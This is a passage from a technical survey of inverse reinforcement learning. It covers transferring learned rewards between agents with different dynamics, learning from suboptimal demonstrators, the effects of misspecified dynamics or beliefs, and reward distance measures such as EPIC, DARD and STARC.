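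The second ratio also has a version that counts states regardless of action. In both versions, the best target policy starts from the situations in the target data, so the demonstrations have to cover those situations and everything the policy does next.

Making up for poor coverage can take much more data. In the bound for their main method, the squared error from the source is proportional to the ratios of target occupancy to source demonstrations, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrated transitions. If those ratios become ten times larger, keeping the same bound requires a hundred times as many transitions.

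Hao and colleagues compare two ways of using the data. The sequential method, which they call "modular", first fits values to the expert's behaviour and calculates a reward from them. It then holds this reward fixed and fits values for the target. The coupled method fits both sets of values in a single optimisation. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer.

With limited data, the first fit of the sequential method satisfies the source equations only approximately. The remaining error, called a residual, goes into the reward, and the second step treats it as part of the expert's reward. The coupled method includes a correction in the target equation. It uses the source residual to determine how far off the source values are, then calculates the resulting error in the reward and cancels its main effect. Coupling doesn't correct errors in the estimated transition probabilities,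 which affect both methods.

They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight actions, which combine antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The anchor was no treatment. The target environment had slightly different transition probabilities and a higher discount factor, and it supplied 25,000 episodes of 20 steps. The target λ sets how random the new policy should be. With only 2,500 episodes from the source, the average results were:

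| Target λ | Squared error in state values, sequential | Same, coupled | Lost return, sequential | Same, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Coupling reduced the error in the values by a factor of about 8 to 12, but it improved the treatment policies by only 1 to 4%. A policy depends on how the values of the actions in a state compare, so an error that raises or lowers all of those values together has little effect on the policy. The more accurate values would be more useful for predicting how well patients would do. Coupling's advantage shrank as the number of source episodes grew, and it persisted when the difference between the two environments was about six times larger.

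The learned reward can be badly wrong when the demonstrations rarely include the anchor action, which here is no treatment. One variant of the coupled method starts from the sequential solution and then corrects both sets of values together. Its source values were as accurate as the coupled method's when weighted by how often each state and action appeared in the demonstrations, but its reward error was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the coupled method and 5.6 for the sequential one. Each reward is calculated by comparing an action with no treatment, and the variant's values for no treatment were badly wrong in some states. These mistakes barely changed the weighted error, so they must be in states where the expert almost never withheld treatment. However, they affect the reward of every treatment in those states.

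The simulator was a mild test of coverage because every transition possible in the target was also possible in the source, and the target data came from a policy that followed the source expert 80% of the time. Hao and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the expert's λ, and they acknowledge that demonstrations from different experts or institutions may differ in randomness.

### Demonstrators who are each good at something different

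So far each agent has pursued the reward well, apart from some randomness. Kim and colleagues study demonstrators who make systematic mistakes, for example because they don't know that a shortcut exists. The demonstrators all act in the same environment, and none needs to be optimal.

For each demonstrator k, the learner declares a limit ε_k on how much return the demonstrator loses compared with the best possible policy. A reward is feasible if, for every k,

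(best possible return under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ ε_k.

Returns are per step, and the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. Without this constraint on the rewards, the learner could satisfy any limit by scaling the reward down. Each demonstrator has its own set of feasible rewards, and the learner keeps only the rewards that lie in all of these sets, so a new demonstrator can shrink the joint set but never enlarge it. If all the declared limits are correct, the joint set contains the true reward.

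A new demonstrator narrows the set of feasible rewards exactly when it would lose more than its declared limit under some reward in that set. A demonstrator that repeats what others have done, with the same limit, adds nothing, but one that visits new situations will often rule out more rewards. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited 50 combinations of state and action, and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere. A reward function that gives 1/50 for each visited combination and zero for the rest fits all the earlier demonstrators. Under this reward, the new demonstrator loses 0.2/50 = 0.004, so it rules the reward out if its declared limit is below 0.004.

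One of the paper's guarantees, which depends on having good demonstrators, bounds how far the learner remains from a reward that makes the truly optimal policy optimal. This error is no larger than the distance between the optimal occupancy measure and some mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, plus the same mixture of their limits.

Another guarantee doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Under any candidate reward, a demonstrator's loss is the sum of two parts:

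- the return that the truly optimal policy loses compared with the best policy for the candidate reward;
- the return that the demonstrator loses compared with the truly optimal policy.

If the candidate is wrong enough that the first part exceeds δ, and the second part is at least ε_k − δ, then the total exceeds ε_k and the learner can reject the candidate. If every reward this wrong fails the test for at least one demonstrator, the remaining error is at most δ.

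For example, suppose a robot knows only one of 20 shortcuts, and the learner knows how much the robot loses by missing the other 19. If a candidate reward wrongly made the robot's shortcut a bad choice but valued the others correctly, the robot would lose more than the known amount, so the learner can reject that reward. A second robot that knows a different shortcut lets the learner rule out the same mistake about that shortcut. Robots that together cover many shortcuts can therefore substitute for a single near-optimal demonstrator.

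But visiting every situation isn't enough to meet the condition. Suppose there are two equally important junctions, and each of two robots makes the right choice at only one of them. If we reverse the reward at both junctions, each robot is still right at one and wrong at the other, so it loses exactly as much as before. The reversed reward is therefore feasible, even though the robots together demonstrated every correct choice. The learner still needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards, such as the comparison with a much worse policy.

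Kim and colleagues tested the feasible set with this rule on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. They measured how much the truly optimal policy lost under the learned reward. The loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a standard maximum-entropy method, which treats mistakes as randomness, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator instead knew all the previous demonstrators' portals and one more, the losses with 20 demonstrators were 0.002 for the feasible set and 0.330 for the maximum-entropy method.

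The maximum-entropy method fails because it gives more reward to whatever the demonstrators do often. Suppose one demonstrator chooses the better of two options 99% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.01, and three others always choose the worse option, with a limit of 1. With λ = 1 for everyone, the likelihood is highest when the worse option gets all the reward. But a limit of 1 rules out nothing, so the feasible set depends only on the good demonstrator and allows the worse option an advantage of at most about 0.01. As in the x² example, the model is wrong about the agents, so the answer depends on how much data each one provides.

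Kim and colleagues also tried a version of their method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with arithmetic problems that require up to five tool calls. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and produced incorrect calls for the others. The learned model ranked the correct answer above an answer with at most one error 64% of the time when it learned from one demonstrator, and 75% when it learned from all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

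These results depend on the declared limits. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high rules out little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. If the demonstrators have different dynamics, the learner must also calculate each one's best possible return separately. Otherwise it would count the weak delivery robot's preference for the corridor as a mistake, even though the corridor is the better route for that robot.

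## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong dynamics?

A learner that is wrong about what an agent's actions do can still find a reward that fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, but the error in the assumed dynamics makes that reward wrong.

### Inability mistaken for dislike

Suppose agent A acts under the dynamics P_A, and the learner explains its behaviour with other dynamics, P_B. A's action frequencies satisfy

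λ log π_A(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P_A(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s),

where V is A's value function under the true reward. The learner starts from the same frequencies but uses its own transition probabilities:

r̂(s,a) = λ log π_A(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P_B(s'|s,a) v(s').

The choice of v changes r̂ only by potential shaping under P_B, so we can take v = V. Substituting the first equation into the second then leaves

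r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ (P_A(s'|s,a) − P_B(s'|s,a)) V(s').

The last term is the error, the difference between the action's actual future value to A and the learner's estimate of that value.

For example, suppose an action fails 20% of the time, the learner assumes that it never fails, and success is worth 10 more than failure. With γ = 0.9, the action's expected future value is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 lower than the learner calculates. The agent therefore chooses the action less often than the learner predicts, so the learner underestimates the action's reward by 1.8. If the learner instead assumed a 20% failure rate for an action that always works, it would overestimate the reward by 1.8.

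In the earlier example, a mistake about the weak delivery robot's motor led the learner to infer a ramp reward of −5.05 instead of −1. If the strong robot uses this reward, it behaves like the weak robot and takes the ramp 8% of the time instead of 82%. If the weak robot uses it, it tries the ramp only about once in 700 choices, because the risk of stalling counts twice, once in the reward and once in the robot's own dynamics.

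A wrong discount factor has a similar effect. If the learner assumes 0.95 when the agent's discount factor is 0.9, it infers a reward that is 0.5 too low for any action that leads to a state worth 10 more. A learner that assumes a discount factor of zero infers the myopic reward, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows is the true reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one.

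The learner can't tell from one agent's choices that it has assumed the wrong dynamics, because the formula for r̂ fits those choices perfectly whatever transition probabilities the learner assumes. It can detect the mistake from recorded outcomes, but agents seldom attempt what they are bad at, so the records contain few examples of those actions. It can also detect the mistake by comparing several agents, if no single reward fits all of them under the assumed dynamics.

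### Pooling agents as if they were one

A learner can inadvertently assume the wrong dynamics by pooling all the agents' records and estimating a single set of transition probabilities, P̄. The reward it infers for agent i is then wrong by γ Σ (P_i(s'|s,a) − P̄(s'|s,a)) V_i(s'). The learner overrates an action's reward for agents that perform the action better than P̄ predicts and underrates it for agents that perform it worse.

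Suppose the strong and weak robots pass the junction equally often. The strong robot makes about 92% of the attempts at the ramp, so the pooled success rate is 91%, compared with 95% for the strong robot and 50% for the weak one. If the learner applies the pooled rate to both robots and uses the true values of the dock and of stalling, it would infer a ramp reward of −0.66 from the strong robot alone and −4.71 from the weak robot alone. If it fits one reward to the pooled choices, 45% of which are for the ramp, it gets −2.4.

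The errors don't cancel because the strong robot makes most of the attempts at the ramp, while the weak robot accounts for most of the times a robot skips it. In the pooled data, the ramp nearly always works, but robots often skip it. A strong robot that used the reward learned from the pooled data would take the ramp only about 54% of the time.

### How much performance a mismatch costs

An early analysis is Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. They study a learner that doesn't know the expert's dynamics and tries to visit each state as often as the expert did. The reward depends only on the state. Their theorem compares the policy learned from an expert in the learner's own environment with the policy learned from an expert in a different one. In the learner's environment, the two policies' true returns differ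 by at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. To find d, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total.

A 20% failure rate that the learner doesn't share gives d = 0.4, because 20% of the probability moves from success to failure. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 36. But no two policies' returns can differ by more than 20, so the bound is informative only when d is below about 0.22.

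A small example shows how the loss arises. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a bad state worth −1 per step. The expert always chooses the first action, but 20% of the time it accidentally ends up in the bad state. The same action never fails for the learner, so it matches the expert's visits by deliberately going to the bad state 20% of the time, and loses 3.6 of a possible 9. Viano and colleagues use this example to argue that their bound is tight. The loss grows in proportion to d, as the bound does, but at γ = 0.9 it is only a tenth of the bound.

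Their remedy is to train the policy alongside an opponent. At each step the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst move available. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute how often the policy and the opponent together visit each state.
2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visits more often than this, and lower the reward of states it visits less often.
3. Recompute the best policy and the worst opponent for the new reward.

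At the end, the learner keeps the policy and discards the opponent. In the example, an opponent with 20% control accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the policy always chooses the good state and the loss disappears. The general guarantee, however, is looser than the standard method's, except in some cases where the learner can't reproduce the expert's visits at all.

The main evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Viano and colleagues used four gridworlds and a fifth environment whose reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. At each step, noise could send the agent to a random square, with a probability between 0 and 0.2 for the expert and between 0 and 0.1 for the learner. The standard method got worse as the expert's noise rose above the learner's. The robust method stayed close to the best policy for the true reward, though it was sometimes slightly worse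 than the standard method when the expert's noise was low. These comparisons used the best of four values of α, from 0.8 to 0.95, which a user can't identify this way without the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to about half of d, but this still requires a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) extends worst-case planning to pretrained models that contain many policies, each selected by a code. The learner chooses the code whose policy best imitates the expert under the least favourable dynamics within a set distance of those in the recordings. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds how far a wrong dynamics model can distort the estimate of the state when agents can't observe it directly.

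Other methods discard the demonstrations that the learner could not reproduce. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes one that trains a model to identify the action behind each recorded step, or to output "None" if the learner has no such action. The survey notes that this model can be hard to train accurately. Discarding demonstrations also reduces coverage, which matters if other agents will use the reward.

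### Why a small error in the dynamics can still be serious

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a nearly correct model of the dynamics doesn't always give a nearly correct reward, even though Viano and colleagues' bound approaches zero as the mismatch does. They consider the three standard models of an expert: one that always takes a best action, one that applies a softmax to the ordinary Q without a randomness bonus, and the entropy-regularised expert.

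If the assumed transition probabilities differ at all from the real ones, none of these models guarantees a reward with the right optimal behaviour. Even when the difference is tiny, none guarantees an error below 0.5, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The same holds for a wrong discount factor in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A wrong λ, however, only rescales the reward inferred from a single expert.

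The proof depends on which dynamics we use to judge the learned reward. Since the learner's assumed dynamics differ from the real ones, the dynamics we use can match at most one of them.

- If they differ from the assumed dynamics, some rewards that the learner can't tell apart disagree completely about what is good.
- If they differ from the real dynamics, two experts with completely different rewards, as judged there, can behave identically. The learner infers the same reward for both, so it must be badly wrong about at least one.

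By the error formula, a learner that misjudges a success rate by one percentage point gets the reward wrong by only 0.09 if success is worth 10 more than failure, but by 90 if it is worth 10,000 more. The expert's behaviour alone doesn't rule out the second case, because shaping can make differences in value arbitrarily large without changing that behaviour. Skalse and Abate's result is compatible with Viano and colleagues' earlier bound because it allows rewards of any size and measures relative error, whereas the bound limits the size of the reward and measures the loss in absolute terms. Skalse and Abate rule out a guarantee that holds for every reward, but their result doesn't imply that small mistakes usually do great damage. A learner with good reason to think that the values are moderate can tolerate some error in the dynamics.

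Skalse and Abate find the result for discount factors surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They conclude that people who use IRL to learn preferences should evaluate the resulting rewards carefully.

A learner that is wrong about the dynamics causes more trouble than an expert that is slightly wrong about the goal. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for an expert with a different λ also holds when the expert is slightly wrong about the goal, provided that the learner has the dynamics right.

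### Agents that misjudge their own abilities

People often have wrong beliefs about what their own actions will do. The error formula still applies if P_A stands for the dynamics the agent believes in, because the agent plans with those. A learner that knows the real dynamics perfectly can therefore still infer the wrong reward.

Suppose the weak robot believes that it has a strong motor. It takes the ramp 82% of the time and stalls on half of its attempts. A learner that uses the real success rate infers a ramp reward of +3.05 instead of −1. The learner should use the dynamics the robot believes in to infer the reward, and the real dynamics to plan with that reward.

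In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) looked for such beliefs in 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions fit a model with a slower game speed better than they fit the real physics.

The researchers then used this model to help the players. For each key press, the system inferred where the player expected the craft to go and chose the real action that would bring it closest to there. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The system assisted each player using a model trained on the pooled unassisted play of earlier participants. A check against each player's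 own data gave the same model, so pooling did no harm here. The study tested the inferred beliefs only as a way to assist players and did not try to recover their rewards.

### Inferring rewards and beliefs together

If the learner doesn't know what the agent believes, it could try to infer the beliefs along with the reward. This adds a large ambiguity, because for any beliefs the learner considers, the formula for r̂ gives a reward that fits the agent's choices perfectly. For example, the weak robot's 8% fits a believed success rate of 50% and a ramp reward of −1 just as well as a believed success rate of 95% and a ramp reward of −5.05.

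On the grid of 100 squares, a policy already leaves 100 numbers in the reward undetermined. If the agent's beliefs about the next state can be anything, they add 39,600 unknowns. Observing more agents doesn't help if each has its own unknown beliefs, because each new agent's policy provides only 300 numbers while its beliefs add another 39,600 unknowns. The rank condition avoids this problem by assuming that the learner knows each agent's dynamics.

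*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner generally can't recover an agent's true reward if it also doesn't know how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. This holds even if the learner prefers simple explanations, so it needs further assumptions.

The most common assumption is that the agent's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. The learner can then estimate those beliefs from recorded outcomes. Rawat and Rust describe rational expectations as a strong assumption.

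Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, proposed a method that in principle allows the agent's beliefs about the dynamics to differ from the real dynamics. It has separate parameters for the reward, the agent's beliefs and the real dynamics, and chooses them to make the recorded actions and outcomes as likely as possible. In their experiments, however, they set the beliefs equal to the real dynamics.

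One experiment tested whether an agent's choices help to estimate the dynamics. A simulated agent crossed a landscape from a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time in the open and 30% of the time in forest. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than a standard one that estimated the dynamics from outcomes alone, and its estimates also worked better on a second landscape. An agent that avoids the forest provides few examples of forest moves, but a learner can infer from its detours that such moves are unreliable. This inference was possible because the agent's beliefs were correct and the reward had only two weights, one for brightness and one for the goal. If every square had had its own reward, the detours could equally have meant that the agent disliked the forest.

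Reddy and colleagues instead assume that the learner can first watch the agent perform tasks with known rewards. The learner finds the beliefs about the dynamics that best explain the agent's actions on those tasks, then uses them to infer rewards on new ones. A single known task isn't enough, because the learner could explain the actions by supposing that the agent expects every action to lead straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, provided the agent's beliefs stay the same across them.

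They also tried restricting the agent's beliefs so that it may confuse one action with another but expects only outcomes that some real action could produce. With four actions, this leaves 12 unknown numbers per square. Each known task provides three, so counting unknowns suggests that at least four tasks are needed.

One test of the approach used a grid of 49 squares and a simulated user whose controls were scrambled. The user might press "left" and move down, while still believing the button meant left. Standard IRL with the real dynamics failed to recover a useful reward, but IRL succeeded when it used the user's beliefs about the controls, inferred from their behavior on known tasks. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which inferred rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach.

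The rules of an activity sometimes provide the known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that took the reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By assuming some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning. Partial knowledge of the reward can also help. *Supervised Reward Inference* mentions a study that estimated drivers' skill from the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle.

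A learner can sometimes identify both beliefs and preferences without knowing the rewards. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2021) proves this for a class of economic models, with and without a final period, and applies the method to American women's decisions about work. A final period can help here for the same reason a deadline helps when only the reward is unknown.

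If none of these assumptions is credible, the learner can keep every explanation that fits the observed behaviour and work out what they all imply. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for an agent's model of the world, including its rewards. It works out which actions the agent might take in a changed environment, given that its model could be any that fits its past behaviour.

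## How can one tell whether two learned rewards mean the same thing?

Rewards inferred separately from several agents usually differ numerically, even if the agents share a reward. Some of the differences are harmless shaping, but others would lead an agent to the wrong place, and one can't tell which are which from the numbers alone.

### How comparing numbers misleads

The simplest measure treats two rewards as points in space and takes the straight-line distance between them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this distance can be large even when two rewards rank policies identically, as with a reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000. It can also be small when they rank policies in opposite orders, as with a tiny reward and its negative.

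Correlation does not depend on scale, but shaping still distorts it. In the two-state example, the true reward and the misleading reward r′ have a correlation of −0.71 over the four combinations of state and action, although they are equivalent for agent A. Shaping can just as easily produce a high correlation between rewards that lead to different behavior. Adding the shaping term for A with v(0) = 10 and v(1) = −10 to both the true reward and its negative gives two rewards that correlate at 0.999, although one leads A to state 1 and the other to state 0.

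Some researchers instead correlate the returns that two rewards assign to recorded episodes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) shows that shaping doesn't affect this correlation in endless tasks if every episode starts in the same state, because shaping then adds the same amount to every return. If the starting states vary, enough shaping can push the correlation between any two rewards arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

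A fixed dataset can also omit the situations where two rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze where the agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The returns under the two rewards correlated almost perfectly on recordings of an expert, which had no reason to go near that spot. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward.

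### Ranking all policies alike

A better definition treats two rewards as equivalent under given dynamics if they rank all policies in the same order. Semantic consistency requires this equivalence under every agent's dynamics.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards are equivalent in this sense exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
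- potential shaping;
- redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Redistribution applies only to rewards that depend on the next state. A reward r(s,a) can still be scaled, or shaped by a term averaged over the agent's own dynamics, without changing the ranking of policies. If the agent can reach every state, two rewards that give the same ranking for one distribution of starting states do so for all of them.

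The definition covers all policies, not only the best one, because the best one may become unavailable. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learner that infers the order A, C, B. An agent following the inferred order goes to A, as it should, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

By this standard, an entropy-regularised expert reveals everything that matters for its own dynamics, since the rewards that fit its behaviour differ only by shaping. A deterministic expert reveals much less, because Skalse and Abate show that knowing every optimal action in every state doesn't generally determine the ranking of the other policies, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

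### Remove the shaping, rescale, compare

This definition leads to a recipe for measuring how far apart two rewards are:

1. Remove the shaping from each reward.
2. Divide each result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Distances of this kind are called pseudometrics because they can be zero for rewards with different numerical values, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

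Skalse and Abate's standard version removes the shaping by orthogonal projection. An agent's shaping terms form a subspace, and subtracting the shaping term nearest to a reward leaves a remainder perpendicular to that subspace. Each remainder is divided by its length, and the distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between the results. This equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the remainders. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies alike, about 0.71 when the remainders are perpendicular, and 1 when the rankings are exact opposites.

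For agent A, the shaping terms are all combinations of a constant and the list (0.1, 1.9, −0.1, −1.9), with entries in the order of the table below. For B, the list is (1.9, 0.1, −1.9, −0.1). Projecting and rescaling the two rewards gives the following.

| State and action | True reward, for A | r′, for A | True reward, for B | r′, for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
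| 0, move | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1, stay | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1, move | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The distance between the true reward and r′ is 0 under A's dynamics and 1, the largest possible, under B's. B's best policy under r′ is therefore its worst under the true reward. The wrong corridor cost in the delivery example also gives a distance of 0 for the strong robot and 1 for the weak one. So two rewards can be equivalent for one agent and opposite for another, and the distance under one agent's dynamics is no evidence of the distance under another's. To check semantic consistency, one has to compute the distance for every agent and take the largest.

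### Three distances and what they guarantee

The best-known distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), is due to Gleave and colleagues. It doesn't require the dynamics. It applies to rewards R(s,a,s') that may depend on the next state, and removes the kind of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell studied, which depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when both the action and the next state are random, and let M̄ be the average of M over all states. EPIC replaces the reward with

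R(s,a,s') + γ M(s') − M(s) − γ M̄.

Shaping changes R and M by amounts that cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and returns the distance √((1 − ρ)/2).

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent uses the best policy for one reward when the other is true, its loss is at most

16 K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

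K is the largest ratio of how often the two rewards' best policies make a transition to how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. The bound holds under any dynamics, including unseen ones, as long as K is finite, but it is loose. With two states, two actions and a uniform distribution, K can be as large as 8, and the factor 16K/(1 − γ) is then 1,280 at γ = 0.9.

The dynamics still affect EPIC through the transitions used to compute it. In the two-state example, with all states and actions weighted equally, the EPIC distance between the true reward and r′ is 0 if the transitions come from A, 1 if they come from B, and 0.91 if every conceivable transition counts equally. A distance of 0 on A's transitions guarantees nothing about B, because B makes transitions that are missing from A's data, so K is infinite. Mirage has the same problem, with an EPIC distance from the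 true reward of 0.00005 on the expert's transitions and 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions.

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue that EPIC's broad coverage causes trouble for learned rewards because its averages include impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data cover such transitions, so their learned rewards are arbitrary and distort the distance. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics, which keeps the averages close to transitions that can happen. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. But Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on the loss,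 and they intend DARD for settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and use.

That condition fails for agents with different dynamics, since a transition that is impossible for one robot may be routine for another. Comparing rewards for the second robot requires evaluating them on the transitions missing from the first robot's data. DARD avoids those transitions if it uses the first robot's model, and EPIC includes them, but neither can make up for the missing data.

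STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that follow the recipe above and require the agent's dynamics. They all remove both redistribution and shaping. Besides orthogonal projection, Skalse and colleagues offer a method that works in large environments. It replaces the reward of each action with its advantage over any fixed policy, such as random actions. The advantage is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy throughout. This method requires only sampled transitions. In the two-state example, the advantages over random actions are 0.45 or −0.45 for A under both rewards. For B, they are 0.45 or −0.45 under the true reward and −8.55 or 8.55 under r′.

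The guarantee for STARC covers all policies, not only the best ones. Suppose the learned reward rates policy π′ at least as highly as π. Then switching from π to π′ loses at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × (STARC distance),

where U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. There is also a lower bound of the same form: some switch that the learned reward approves loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small STARC distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. These proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

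Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC has no upper bound of this relative kind, because a reward can be large while the returns of all policies are nearly equal. EPIC can also be positive for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order under any dynamics. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and no return can be lost. The disagreement is mostly about purpose, since EPIC is meant to give one number for all dynamics, which has to be conservative, whereas STARC gives a sharper number for one agent.

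In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Changing how size and distance were measured cut the correlation for EPIC's adjusted rewards from 0.778 to 0.052. Estimates from samples can also be far too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, compared with 1.71 between the true reward and its negative. The order of the rewards was still right, so such estimates are more useful for ranking candidates than for deciding whether one is good enough.

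### Which ambiguities stay harmless when the dynamics change?

Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance to study how far a reward inferred from one agent's behaviour can be trusted in another environment. Their theorems cover the three standard models of an expert and allow rewards to depend on the next state. If the transition probabilities change even slightly in one state, any behaviour the agent could show fits some rewards that are as far apart as possible under the new dynamics. The same is true if only the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

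They illustrate the result for transition probabilities with a grid that wraps round at the edges. On a slippery version, an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, the upper right or the lower right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any step rightwards, straight or diagonal. Another gives −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both change sign for the matching steps leftwards and are 0 for straight steps up or down. Trying to go right gives 1 on average under either reward, so the agent behaves identically. On a grid without slipping, every step is straight, and the two rewards are opposites.

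For rewards r(s,a), shaping has the same effect. Suppose u is a shaping term for A but not for B. Then A's behaviour fits r + tu for every number t. When t is very large, u dominates B's ranking of policies, and switching the sign of t nearly reverses that ranking. Transfer is therefore safe only under the condition that Rolland and colleagues found, applied with A as the only teacher.

Two rewards that are equivalent under one discount factor can similarly differ under another. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a goal directly or through a midpoint. With γ = 0.9, adding 90 to the reward for reaching the midpoint and subtracting 100 from the reward for the next step leaves the return of the midpoint route unchanged, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With γ = 0.95, the same change lowers that return by 5, and a change ten times as large lowers it by 50.

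| Change to the reward | Same agent | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Adding a constant everywhere | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Shaping based on the state actually reached | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
| Shaping averaged over the old dynamics | Harmless | Can mislead | Can mislead |
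| Redistribution among outcomes | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless |

Skalse and Abate also prove that two rewards rank every possible gamble over paths the same way exactly when they differ by positive scaling and shaping based on the state actually reached. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the only such shaping is a constant, so recovering r(s,a) up to a constant is enough for any recipient. This is slightly more than semantic consistency requires, because no agent's dynamics can produce every gamble. For instance, if only one action in one state gives reward, dividing its positive reward differently between two possible outcomes never changes the ranking of policies.

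Like Skalse and Abate's result on wrong dynamics, these theorems allow rewards of any size, so they don't rule out ε-transferability to nearby dynamics. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restrictions.

### Training a policy and measuring its loss

The most direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward under each agent's dynamics and measure how much less true return it earns than the best policy for that agent. In the two-state example without randomness, a policy trained on r′ loses no return for A and loses 9 for B, out of a possible 9 or 10 depending on where B starts. This loss is in units people care about, and it doesn't depend on how one chooses to measure distance between rewards.

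The test checks only the top-ranked behaviour, so a good result can be misleading. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards that lead to the same path on a 3-by-3 grid when moves always succeed. If the agent may slip, one of the rewards leads it to take a longer path to avoid a cliff. Testing only without slipping would wrongly suggest that the rewards are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

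A policy trained on a learned reward may also score badly because the training failed, even if the reward is good. In the maze experiments, Gleave and colleagues trained policies on several rewards, then repeated the training after moving the wall. With the wall moved, policies trained on a reward learned from preferences scored −5.0, better than the −6.6 of policies trained on the true reward. No reward can beat the true one if training works perfectly, so differences of this size reflect the training.

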